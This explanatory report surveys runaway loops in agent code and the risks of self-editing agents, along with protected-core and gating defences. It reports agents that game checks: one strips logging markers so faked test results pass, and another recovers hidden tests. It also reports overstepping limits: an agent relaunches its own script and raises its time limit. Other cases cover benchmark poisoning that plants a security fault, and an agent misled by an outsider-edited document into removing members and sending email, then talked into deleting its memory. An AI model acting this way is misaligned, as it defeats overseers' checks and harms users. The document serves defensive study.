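Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 open-source agent projects containing 33.4 million lines of Python. Each project used at least one of eight frameworks and had at least one star on GitHub. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. Two reviewers inspected each report, and the team confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six reports flagged loops whose limits were hard to find, such as a counter outside the loop or a framework's default of three iterations.

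| Failure pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Chat between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycle without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

The reviewers marked 23 of the 68 as having no exit. Many of the other 45 would probably pass a check that looks only for an exit.

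One failure was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a model for other developers. In simplified form, the code does this:

```
repeat forever:
    reply = model(messages, tools)
    if reply has no tool request and no text:
        add "Respond with a real output." to messages
    else:
        return reply
```

The loop is a reasonable way to handle an occasional empty reply, but if the model keeps returning nothing, perhaps because of a faulty setting, the only limit is the size of its context. If each retry adds a 10-token sentence and the context holds 200,000 tokens, the loop could make about 20,000 calls and process 2 billion input tokens, which would cost $10,000 at $5 per million without caching. The code looks like a single step of a LangGraph workflow. If so, LangGraph's step limit wouldn't help, because it would count the whole loop as one step. Limiting the loop to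 three attempts would fix the problem.

A general coding agent did worse at finding these failures. Hou and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex the 264 projects with candidates and three minutes for each, using the same underlying model as IAL-Scan:

| Result | IAL-Scan | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 74 | 140 |
| Confirmed failures found, of 68 | 68 | 50 |
| Projects that ended in a timeout or error | 0 | 75 |
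| Average tokens per project | 4,200 | 141,900 |
| Average time per project | 31 seconds | 116 seconds |

The comparison favors IAL-Scan because the 68 failures are the ones it had already found. Codex might also have done better with more time. The difference in cost is more convincing, especially for a team that wants to run the check after every code change.

To look for failures that IAL-Scan had missed, reviewers examined 239 places flagged only by Codex or by a simpler method that gave a language model the code one file at a time. They confirmed seven more failures, mostly in LangGraph cycles, handwritten tool loops and conversations between agents. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of 75 known failures, or 91%, but its real detection rate could be much lower. The count leaves out failures that all three methods missed, and nobody ran the other two methods on the remaining 6,285 projects.

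The tool's results also varied between runs. The graph analysis gave the same 340 candidates each time, but after the language model's review the tool reported 68 of the confirmed failures in the first run, 64 in the second and 60 in the third, where the review had removed eight real failures. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, only 41 remained. Skipping the review would keep all 68, along with 272 false alarms. A sensible compromise would be to run the review several times and keep every candidate that passes at least once, because each review is inexpensive.

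The 68 failures are weak evidence of how often agents run away. The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, but a confirmed failure is a code path that can repeat without a strong bound, whether or not it has done so in a run. Some of these loops may always end after two turns because the model behaves well, and some projects may have no users. The search also missed an unknown number of failures and covered only Python projects with public code. Calculating a failure rate would require counting runs, which can't be done from source code.

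### Cycles that aren't in the code

Some cycles pass through systems that a checker doesn't analyze. Suppose a coding agent files a bug report whenever a test fails, and the company's ticket system starts a new agent for every report. If the new agent can't fix the bug, it files another report. Neither program contains a loop, but together they can run forever. IAL-Scan has limited support for custom schedulers and for stopping rules that depend on outside systems. A hop counter would work here only if the harness wrote it into each ticket and the ticket system passed it on to the next agent.

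A program may also change its own graph while it runs, for example by adding an agent to a team. Xavier and colleagues note that their results then don't hold until someone checks the new graph. A checker may also make the opposite error and report a path that no run can take. For example, a router might have arrows to both "refund" and "cancel" even though the shop's rules never allow one after the other.

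A proof of termination doesn't show that the run will do anything useful. Hou and colleagues exclude loops whose lack of progress depends on what the text means, because it can't be detected from the code alone. A writer agent and a critic agent limited to ten rounds can use all ten exchanging the same two complaints. Bhardwaj and colleagues had this problem with their own system while preparing their paper. The agent program behind one loop was returning empty output, and the logs didn't record it. On every run, the loop used all its attempts and then stopped as proved, without doing any useful work.

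## What goes wrong when an agent can edit itself?

A proof that a loop will end applies only to the program someone checked. An agent that can edit that program can invalidate the proof by changing a single number. Self-edits can also cause harm unrelated to loops, because each edit affects every later run until someone finds and reverses it.

If the shop's agent refunds an order by mistake, the shop loses the price of one order. If the agent instead adds "refund any order without a delivery date" to its standing instructions, and ten such orders come in every day, the shop pays 300 wrong refunds in 30 days. Someone who checked only the latest refund would conclude that the agent had followed its instructions.

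A bad edit can also carry over into later edits, because the edited agent makes them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a research agent that rewrites its own code. Each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits, and in eight days the system found seven successive improvements. A fault in the first could have carried over into the other six.

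Finally, an edit can change the limit or the test that would have caught it, whereas an ordinary bad action leaves both in place. Harmful self-edits come in four kinds:

| Failure | Example | Why people may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The edit breaks the agent | A coding agent rewrites its editing tool and can no longer change files | They usually notice, but the agent may be unable to repair itself |
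| The edit games the score | The agent alters the log that a test reads | The score goes up |
| Memory drifts | Notes on past successes slowly change how the agent treats new cases | No single note is wrong |
| The agent adopts planted content | The agent saves a stranger's rule in its memory | The rule looks like one of the agent's own |

### Code that relaunched itself

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and two universities presented in 2024, shows how self-editing and runaway loops can combine. It proposes machine-learning research ideas, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a paper. It could edit its experiment code, and the researchers limited each run to two hours.

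*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a run in which the system added a command to its experiment script that started the script again. Each copy started another, and the number of processes grew until a person had to step in. On other occasions, when experiments ran out of time, the system tried to raise the time limit instead of making its code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' own accounts of surprising AI behavior, reproduces an edit that changed the limit from two hours to four.

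In the first episode, a self-edit created the loop. A cap on the model's turns or tokens would not have covered the copies, just as it would not have covered Ash's background scripts. If each copy took ten seconds to start the next, there would have been 720 copies after two hours.

In the second case, the agent edited itself in response to a time limit. An agent that started with two hours and doubled its limit whenever time ran out would have 2,048 hours, or about 85 days, after ten edits. Each limit is finite, but none is an effective bound because the agent can keep doubling it.

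The system also got stuck in more ordinary ways. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, reports that it failed to execute five of twelve ideas, often because it cycled through flawed versions of the same code. The cycles ended because its coding assistant could revise an experiment at most five times, and that limit was apparently outside the file the assistant was editing.

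The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that attempts like these are easy to spot and patch with current agents. They also described the environment as a controlled sandbox, although both *The AI Scientist* and a later paper on the system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), call the sandboxing minimal. Neither episode required a plan to escape control. In another run, the system saved a copy of its model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage, apparently through carelessness.

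### Agents that improve their own code

The AI Scientist edited itself as a side effect of its experiments. For the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), self-editing is the purpose. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent in an archive and repeats these steps:

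1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. A fixed procedure examines the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the system discards it.

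The underlying language model never changes, and the agents can't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was almost a third smaller, probably partly because the system had picked the agent for its results on those 50 tasks. Most of the improvement still seems real, since an agent that had evolved only on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as many tasks as the original agent.

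The fifth step handles edits that break the agent. An agent that has lost its ability to edit code can't undo the damage, but the system can go back to an earlier version. Edits that only make the agent worse are harder to handle. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept only the latest working version, one poor edit made later improvements harder. But two ancestors of their best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that rejected every drop in score would have rejected them, along with the line that led to the best agent.

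The DGM's agents can't change the procedure that proposes new features. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent can rewrite both its task agent, which does the work, and its meta agent, which proposes and makes the edits. The system did about as well as the DGM on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The improvement methods it developed on those two tasks also helped it produce better agents for grading olympiad mathematics. Its changes to itself included adding a lasting memory and a way to track its results.

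This extension also lets a bad edit affect how later edits are made. A flawed change to the task agent may show up in the next test, but a flawed change to the meta agent may leave current scores unchanged and affect only later edits. In these experiments, the agents couldn't change the scoring procedure or, except in a preliminary trial, how parents were chosen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

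Other systems leave less time for testing. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

### Edits that raise the score without solving the problem

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the DGM to fix a fault in its language model. With a very long context, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and they had all passed, when it had not called any tool. To detect this, they had the agent's code put special markers around real tool calls in the log. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call.

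One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits. It had removed the markers from its logging code, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the model could go on inventing test results without the checker detecting them. The best agent that had made some real progress scored 1.67. Because the DGM chooses high-scoring agents as parents more often, the cheating agent was likely to produce more offspring.

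The agents in this experiment couldn't see the checking code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that gaming was more common when agents could see it. Hiding the code wasn't enough to prevent gaming, because the checker relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. A score can't be trusted if the agent can alter the records behind it, so those records belong in the protected core too.

An agent may also find the answers to its tests. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports that a hyperagent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered the hidden tests and reference solutions from the version history of its task files. The system's designers confirmed the leak. Older models had run on the same setup, possibly without exploiting the leak, so a test that is safe with one model may not be safe with the next.

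Measurements of ordinary coding agents, which don't edit themselves, suggest that visible tests are a poor basis for choosing edits to large programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature but not a second set that tested those features in combination. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the two pass rates was at most 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs as its compiler.

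Stronger models had smaller gaps, but giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close them. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking". That seems too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to combine two features and fails also adds to it. The distinction matters less for self-editing agents, because a system that selects edits by their visible scores will keep a bad edit that scores well, whether the agent cheated or made a mistake.

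### Faults planted through the benchmark

If test scores determine which edits an agent keeps, someone who supplies the tests can influence what the agent becomes. Roesner and Kohno investigated whether a self-editing agent could pass on a hidden fault in a way similar to one Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture, which their title refers to. Thompson explained how a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) could carry a hidden fault and reinsert it whenever someone rebuilt the compiler from clean source.

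Roesner and Kohno's attacker could supply a benchmark but couldn't directly change the agent or its language model. The poisoned benchmark favored programs that left out a standard security check on web connections. After an agent had evolved on it, Roesner and Kohno gave the agent ten ordinary tasks that involved fetching a web page and gave no reason to skip the check. The agent did each task three times, and they counted how many of the 30 resulting programs lacked the check.

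Researchers tested the DGM, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which edits the written instructions for its coder. The published DGM resisted the attack in early trials, apparently because it is prompted for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks. The researchers changed its prompt before the main experiment, but not the prompts of the other two systems, so their DGM results don't show that the original is vulnerable.

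In seven of the 11 poisoned runs, all 30 programs lacked the security check, while in the other four none did. Eight runs on a clean version of the benchmark also produced no faulty programs. The results are all or nothing because the agents had acquired a standing rule or tool, which they then used either every time or never. For example, the modified DGM with gpt-oss-120b wrote itself a faulty tool in one run but never used it.

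Claude Sonnet 4.5 always included the check in the modified DGM but always left it out in SICA and Hyperagents. A capable model is therefore not enough protection, and the design of the harness probably matters a great deal. The seven faulty agents also left out the check in larger jobs, such as installing a software package, where fetching a page was only a small part of the work. When only the web address indicated the type of connection, 92 of 105 programs lacked the check.

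Roesner and Kohno then took one faulty agent from each system and let it evolve further on other tasks. The table shows how many of 30 programs still lacked the check.

| System and model | Before further evolution | After clean tasks | After general security tasks | After tasks aimed at this fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
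| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The clean tasks gave the agent no reason to remove the fault, because a program without the check works on an honest website. One of the general security tasks covered this check, but its wording often didn't trigger the fault, so the agent could pass without fixing it. Only tasks written by someone who already knew about the fault made a large difference. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept a milder version of it, and the DGM added a safe tool but kept the faulty one.

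With Sonnet 4.5, SICA flagged its own new rule as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a more cautious one. But the original rule remained because leaving out the check passed the tests.

These rates don't predict how often such an attack would work in general. Roesner and Kohno ran each combination of system and model only once or twice, and they chose this fault because it had done well in early trials. A hidden backdoor mostly failed. Another fault, accepting signed data without verifying the signature, appeared in 43 of 48 programs from the modified DGM, 35 from Hyperagents and 15 from SICA. Every task in the poisoned benchmarks also pushed toward the fault. An attacker would attract less attention by hiding a few bad tasks among hundreds of good ones, but nobody knows whether that would work.

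### Drift without an attacker

An agent that learns from its own experience to improve itself can also change in harmful ways that nobody intended, which *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls "misevolution". In the paper's experiments, agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, even though the underlying models' safety training had not changed. Agents that made and reused their own tools also accidentally introduced security flaws. Such problems occurred even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time.

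A simple model shows how true memories can cause drift. Suppose half of the shop's complaints deserve a refund, and the agent starts by refunding half. Customers give a good rating to 90% of refunds and 20% of refusals, and the agent saves a note only about cases with a good rating. If p is the share of cases it refunds, the share of refunds among its notes is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)).

With p = 0.5, refunds make up 82% of the notes. If the agent then follows these notes with new customers, refunds will make up 95% of the next set and 99% of the one after that. Each note accurately records a satisfied customer, but the notes leave out the cases in which a refusal was right but unpopular, so the agent can't recover those cases by rereading them.

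A real agent may drift more slowly, because its instructions and training also favor refusing some refunds. But the example shows why checking each note for accuracy isn't enough. Someone also has to compare the agent's current decisions with its earlier ones, or with a standard that doesn't depend on ratings.

### How much of this applies to everyday agents?

Few people run an evolving archive of agents, but many use agents that can edit their own standing instructions. OpenClaw, the framework behind Ash and Flux, stores an agent's persona, operating instructions, tool notes and user profile in text files that it loads on every turn. According to Shapira and colleagues, the agent can change all of these files. By default, OpenClaw also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist in another editable file, so one bad line could cause the same mistake 48 times a day. Shapira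 and colleagues' agents rarely used the scheduled wake-ups to act on their own.

In a case called "Agent Corruption", someone suggested to Ash, an agent they didn't own, that the two write a constitution for the agents' Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the outsider could still edit the document online. The outsider later added "holidays" when agents had to behave in certain ways. When reminded to check the date, Ash followed the new rules. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and it sent an email without permission. After the outsider added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked.

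Ash edited its memory only once, to save a link that looked harmless. The harmful rules appeared later on the linked page, outside Ash's files, so a record of changes to the memory file would have contained nothing suspicious on the day of the attack. By passing on the link, Ash also gave the outsider a possible way to influence other agents.

In another case, an edit broke the agent. Someone changed their display name to that of Ash's owner and asked for privileged actions. Ash noticed the deception and refused. The person then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the false identity. At this person's request, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. It also accepted a new name and administrator.

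Other attempts failed. One agent refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake system commands and false claims of authority. The researchers had given the agents unrestricted command-line access, which a careful owner might not do.

The laboratory results apply only partly to everyday agents. An everyday agent usually doesn't test hundreds of versions of itself and keep the highest-scoring ones, so it faces less pressure to game a benchmark or absorb a fault from one. A short instruction file is also easier to read than the code of 80 agents. But in SICA and Hyperagents, the fault that survived further evolution was a written instruction, much like a line in an OpenClaw file. There is no obvious reason such a line would disappear sooner from an everyday agent that nobody tests for it.

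Everyday agents are also more exposed than experimental ones in some ways. Ash received messages from people its owner didn't control, but the experimental agents worked in isolation on tasks researchers had chosen. The DGM tests a new version before letting it produce others, while OpenClaw loads an edited instruction file on the next turn, when the agent may already be answering a customer.

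## Which restrictions on self-editing are used, and how well do they work?

Builders of self-improving agents usually divide the system into an area that the agent can edit and a protected core that it can't. The core tests each proposed edit before letting it replace the working version. This should stop an agent from raising its own limits, but it gives less protection against an edit that follows all the rules and still makes the agent worse.

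### Two edits, step by step

The protected core holds the agent's limits, its credentials (passwords and keys for outside services), the logs, the grader that scores its work, and the program that approves edits. The editable area holds instructions, notes and tools. The operating system should enforce the division, because a written instruction to leave the core's files alone would work only as long as the model obeyed it. For example, the agent can run under an account that can't write to those files.

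Suppose the shop's agent proposes two edits. One adds a line to its instructions: "If an order exists but has no delivery date, tell the customer and stop looking." The other raises its turn limit from 30 to 60, because several runs have ended with a "turn limit reached" error. The system handles them like this:

1. **Proposal.** The agent changes a copy of its editable files and states which problem the edit should fix. The current version, number 7, keeps answering customers.
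2. **File check.** The core compares the copy with version 7. The new instruction changes one permitted file, so it goes on to testing. The turn limit is in the core, so the agent can't write to it, and the core rejects any proposal that includes a changed limit. A person can still raise the limit after reading the agent's reasons.
3. **Isolated test.** The core runs version 7 and the edited version on the same old cases in a container, which is a closed-off environment with its own files. The container has no connection to real customers or the payment service. Some cases have delivery dates, to check that the agent still looks them up.
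4. **Approval.** A rule compares scores and costs, or a person reads the edit and the results. Here the edited version makes one lookup where version 7 made five.
5. **Activation.** The core saves the edited version as number 8 and uses it for new runs. Runs already under way finish on version 7, and the log records which version served each customer.
6. **Rollback.** If complaints rise, the core switches back to version 7. This doesn't reverse any refunds or emails, but the log shows which ones to review.

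An agent could also get around the turn limit without changing it. It might add an instruction to create a follow-up task whenever a run is about to reach turn 30. This edit passes the file check because it changes only a permitted file, but it lets the agent use 60 turns on one job. The cost comparison might catch it. Counting turns in the core across the whole job, including follow-up tasks, is more reliable.

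### What Infinity Machine's gate has stopped

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with this design. The agent looks for better solutions to problems that a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit, and it can propose changes to its own prompts, tools, notes and editing procedure. The core contains anything that would let the agent change its own grade. It also records tool calls itself, so the agent can't hide evidence by editing its logging code, as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent did.

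Grading takes place in a separate container. Agents see a public score, but if a task has hidden data, the result depends on a score they don't see. The agents' containers don't include the core's files, the hidden data or any credentials.

The core tests a self-edit on three small programming tasks and two "held-out" tasks, which it keeps separate to check that an improvement carries over. The table lists the main rules and what has happened under each.

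| Rule | Setting | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to core files | Every core file must stay identical to the last byte; an edit may change at most 12 other files | The one graded edit complied |
| No loss of performance | Neither score may fall by more than 0.03 | Main score rose from 0.927 to 0.944; held-out score stayed at 1.000 |
| Limited cost | At most 1.5 times the current version's cost | Rejected the edit, which raised the cost from $2.72 to $5.50 |
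| Review of large gains | A person must review any gain above 0.3 | Not triggered |
| Spending cap on each research run | $4 by default | Reached in five runs |
| Rollback | The core can restore any earlier version | No self-edit became active, so there was none to reverse |

Only the cost rule has stopped a self-edit, and only once. The rejected edit was a set of four notes the system wrote after 16 research runs. One was to test a narrow search for about 60 seconds before committing to a long one. The notes led the agent to run more experiments, which doubled the cost for a gain of 0.017. Ganesan ran each task only once and considers that gain too small to distinguish from noise.

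The spending cap has a better record. Ganesan added it after a single $7.15 run pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88.

The file check has had no real test, but there is good reason to trust it because it is a simple comparison that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The review of large gains is more doubtful. The current version already scored 0.927 and 1.000 on these tasks, so if the maximum is 1, even an edit that cheated its way to a perfect score would gain at most 0.073, too little to trigger a review. A rule to review any edit that removed more than, say, half of the remaining errors would be more useful.

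A protected grader can still score incorrectly. Research agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one round of attempts. One task was to build the smallest model that could add ten-digit numbers, with size measured by the number of adjustable values. An agent cut the count from five to one by writing the other four values into the program as constants. It didn't alter the grader, and it told the operator that a reviewer might object. These agents were editing solutions rather than themselves, but a self-editing agent could exploit a weak test in the same way.

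### When machines approve the grader

Infinity Machine normally requires a person to approve any grader that an agent writes. In its autonomous mode, an agent chooses a research problem and writes the grader, and three checks replace the person:

1. The core runs the grader on cases with known answers.
2. A second agent tries to create invalid solutions that the grader will accept, and the core runs those too.
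3. After the search, another agent, which has never seen the grader, checks the best solution with a program of its own.

Ganesan ran this mode three times. In the first run, the second agent found that the record to beat was out of date. The task listed a code with 215 words as the best known, but someone had already published one with 223. Without that check, the system could have announced a discovery that wasn't new.

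In the second run, all three checks missed a reversed score. The task was to sort 31 inputs with fewer than 180 comparators, the basic parts of a sorting network. The score should have risen from 0 for 186 comparators to 1 for 175, but the scale was reversed, so the existing record of 180 scored 0.45 instead of 0.55. A record-breaking network with 179 would have scored only 0.36. Since the system keeps the highest-scoring solution, it would probably have discarded a new record. No agent found one, so the mistake did no harm this time.

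The checks showed that the grader accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but didn't test whether better networks scored higher. The known cases already included valid networks with 180, 181 and 186 comparators, so comparing their scores would have exposed the error. Ganesan plans to add a check that better solutions score higher. People can make this mistake too. Ganesan reversed the score for a chip-design task, but noticed before any agent started work.

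A reversed score would be more dangerous in the gate that approves self-edits. The gate would reject improvements and accept edits that made the agent worse, and those edits would affect every later run.

### Isolation in other self-editing systems

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves coding agents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Before editing itself, an agent can compare its records from several tasks, or compare its own attempt at a task with another agent's. The system's isolation is similar to that of Hyperagents, in which an agent can also rewrite its procedure for making edits.

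| | Mendel Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents run | Isolated containers | Containers with a restricted workspace | A fresh container for each run |
| Network | None | No general outside access | Off by default; on for two stages of autonomous mode |
| Files outside the work area | Host files are read-only | Outside the restricted workspace | Main file system is read-only; core files are absent |
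| Protection of tests | Agents don't see private tests or their results | Agents don't see the final test tasks | Agents don't see hidden data |

An agent can't change a read-only file but can still read it, so these files shouldn't include passwords or test answers. One hyperagent recovered hidden tests from its task files' version history. It is safer to leave sensitive files out of the container, as Infinity Machine does.

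Zhang, Zhao and colleagues limited hyperagents' time, memory and computing power, kept people involved throughout, and released logs of every prompt, tool call and code change. They point out that hiding the final tests prevents direct leaks but doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores it can see during training.

The experiments on both systems measure how much the agents improve, not how well the containers confine them. Ganesan saw no attempts to escape or read hidden data, but didn't search the records systematically, so doesn't treat this as a measured rate.

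Isolating an agent also doesn't establish that its edits are good. Liu and colleagues warn that an edit can be wrong or fail to generalize even when good evidence supports it. Tests in a container without a network can't show how the agent treats real websites or customers. Liu and colleagues recommend a new safety review before anyone gives such an agent access to working systems or outside services.

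### Settings and instruction files in coding agents

Everyday coding agents mostly rely on permission rules and approval by the user. Anthropic states that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces permissions. A sentence in CLAUDE.md can change what the model tries to do, but it can't give the model permission to do it. If the shop's developer wrote "you may change any setting" in that file, Claude Code would still apply its normal rules.

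Claude Code also gives extra protection to certain folders, including `.claude`, which holds a project's settings, and `.git`, which holds its version history. According to Anthropic, the program never approves writes to protected locations automatically, except in `bypassPermissions` mode and in planning sessions where that mode is available. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments and lets administrators turn it off.

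According to Anthropic, a rule that denies an action applies in every mode, including bypass mode. A user could therefore deny edits to the settings file. The rule has to cover every way of changing the file, because if it covered only the file-editing tool, the agent could still change the file with a shell command.

Instruction files may have weaker protection than settings. Anthropic allows a project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, in either the main project folder or `.claude`. Anthropic doesn't list the main folder as protected, so a CLAUDE.md there may get only the check that applies to ordinary files. Keeping it in `.claude` seems safer.

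These protections are still stronger than OpenClaw's, but an approval prompt covers only part of the staged process. It shows the user an edit without testing it on past cases or comparing its cost, so the user may approve a line that looks sensible but causes problems later. Bugs can also defeat the protection. Researchers have found flaws, since patched, that let coding assistants change their own approval settings.

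### Accepting only edits with a proof

A bad edit can pass its tests. The original Gödel machine would avoid this by requiring a proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program in which one part works on the task and another searches for proofs about the program itself. The designer supplies axioms (statements assumed to be true) about the machine's hardware, starting code and surroundings, and about the value of different outcomes.

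The proof searcher generates possible rewrites. For each, it tries to prove that making the change now has a higher expected value than leaving the code alone. The machine makes the change only when the searcher finds such a proof. A change can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the code alone has value because the machine might later find a better rewrite. The proof has to account for this, so the machine doesn't simply accept the first small improvement. In this sense, Schmidhuber shows that an accepted rewrite is the best available choice, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

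This guarantee depends on how the designer defines value. If only completed jobs count, a proof that 60 turns complete more jobs than 30 would justify raising the turn limit. If money counts too, the decision also depends on the extra cost. In both cases, the limit isn't reserved for a person to change unless the designer builds that requirement into the axioms or the definition of value.

The machine must also ignore helpful changes if it can't prove that they help. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Other statements can be proved, but the proofs take too long to find. Even the shop's harmless instruction would be a problem, because proving that it helps would require axioms about how customers react and what a language model writes after reading the new line, and nobody knows how to write those axioms.

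### How much can an agent change and still learn?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a different danger, which they call the utility-learning tension. An edit may look useful because it improves the agent's results on the data at hand, but it may also make the agent so flexible that those results poorly predict its performance on new cases.

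A program might separate late orders from punctual ones by fitting a curve to past data, with permission to make the curve more complicated whenever this doesn't worsen the fit. A curve of degree d can match any pattern of yes and no answers for d + 1 different points on a line. With degree 9, the program can match ten past orders perfectly even if the answers were decided by coin toss. Each extra degree looks harmless, but a perfect score on those ten orders is no longer evidence of how well the program will classify the eleventh.

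The VC dimension of a family of rules, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible pattern of answers. Here it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the set of all prediction rules it could reach through its edits has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the agent will very probably come close to the best rule in the set, whatever the source of the examples.

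Limiting each version of an agent separately doesn't limit what the agent can become through repeated edits. An agent that can switch to any possible table of answers can match any data, even though each version follows one fixed table and has no flexibility by itself. Infinity Machine's limit of 12 files per edit has the same problem, because it restricts the size of each edit but not the combined effect of many edits.

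Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting an edit. The new version must stay within a family of rules whose capacity has a fixed limit, K. It must also lower the error rate on separate validation data by at least 2ε + t, where ε is the largest likely measurement error and t is the improvement the designer wants. If both measurements are accurate to within ε, then:

true error of new version
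≤ measured error of new version + ε
≤ measured error of old version − ε − t
≤ true error of old version − t.

Each accepted edit therefore reduces the true error by at least t, which also limits how many edits can be accepted. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best reachable rate is 10%, and t is 2 percentage points, it can make at most ten such edits. It could still propose bad edits forever, so the editing loop needs its own budget.

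The necessary amount of data can be large. If we ignore a constant factor, the measurement error is

ε = √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With K = 10 and δ = 5%, 1,300 examples give an ε of about 0.1, so an edit would have to lower the error rate by more than 20 percentage points. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 130,000 examples. A gate with five tasks, like Infinity Machine's, can't come close to this kind of guarantee.

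The proof assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source. A shop doesn't fit these assumptions well, because its customers change with the seasons and the agent's own refunds may affect who complains next. The main results also cover only one kind of edit at a time. In addition, nobody has a practical way to measure the VC dimension of a language model together with its tools and notes.

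Capacity also can't grow without limit on a real computer. A program stored in a million bits has at most 2 to the power of a million versions, so its VC dimension can't exceed a million. The practical danger is that capacity grows much faster than the supply of test cases. If that happens, the agent loses a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but it may still do well on the shop's actual orders.

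Both conditions fail if the agent can rewrite the gate that applies them. Wang and colleagues say that designers must make the gate unchangeable, enforce it from outside, or require every edit to the gate to preserve the same limit on capacity. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect whatever protects the gate. For current agents, a protected core is the simplest of these options.

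### Can reviewers and tests keep up?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could change much faster than people can audit them. Infinity Machine's gate took 57 minutes to grade one edit, so a single copy running for 24 hours could grade about 25. If a person took half an hour to read each edit, reading them all would take more than 12 hours.

An agent that proposes 25 edits a day can keep working without adopting them all. The core can reject edits that fail its tests, queue the rest, and activate only as many as someone has time to review. The agent improves more slowly, but version 7 continues to serve customers.

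If a team lets rules approve routine edits, a large gain in score shouldn't be the only reason for a person to review an edit, because a harmful edit can have an ordinary score. A shop, for example, could also require review of any edit that affects refunds, network access or whose orders the agent follows.

Slow drift is harder to catch. Infinity Machine lets each edit lower a score by up to 0.03, because a difference that small may be noise. Ten such edits could lower the held-out score from 1.00 to 0.70 without breaking that rule. Costs could grow even faster. If each of five edits multiplied the agent's cost by 1.5, the final version would cost 7.6 times as much as the original. Comparing every candidate with the original version as well as the current one would reveal both trends.

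Repeated tests can still miss a change in how an agent responds to correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a test shows only how an agent behaves now, while its safety also depends on whether people can correct it later. An agent might gradually give less weight to corrections while doing its normal work as well as ever. Their small artificial experiment demonstrates this, but they don't claim to have confirmed it in working systems.

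One proposed test would give every version of an agent the same corrections and measure how much its behavior changes. For example, a shop could tell each version to get approval before refunding undelivered orders, then test it on 20 new cases. If version 7 followed the correction in 19 cases and version 20 in only 11, the shop would have reason to suspect that the agent was becoming harder to correct, even if both versions scored equally well on ordinary tasks.

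### Notes that change behavior

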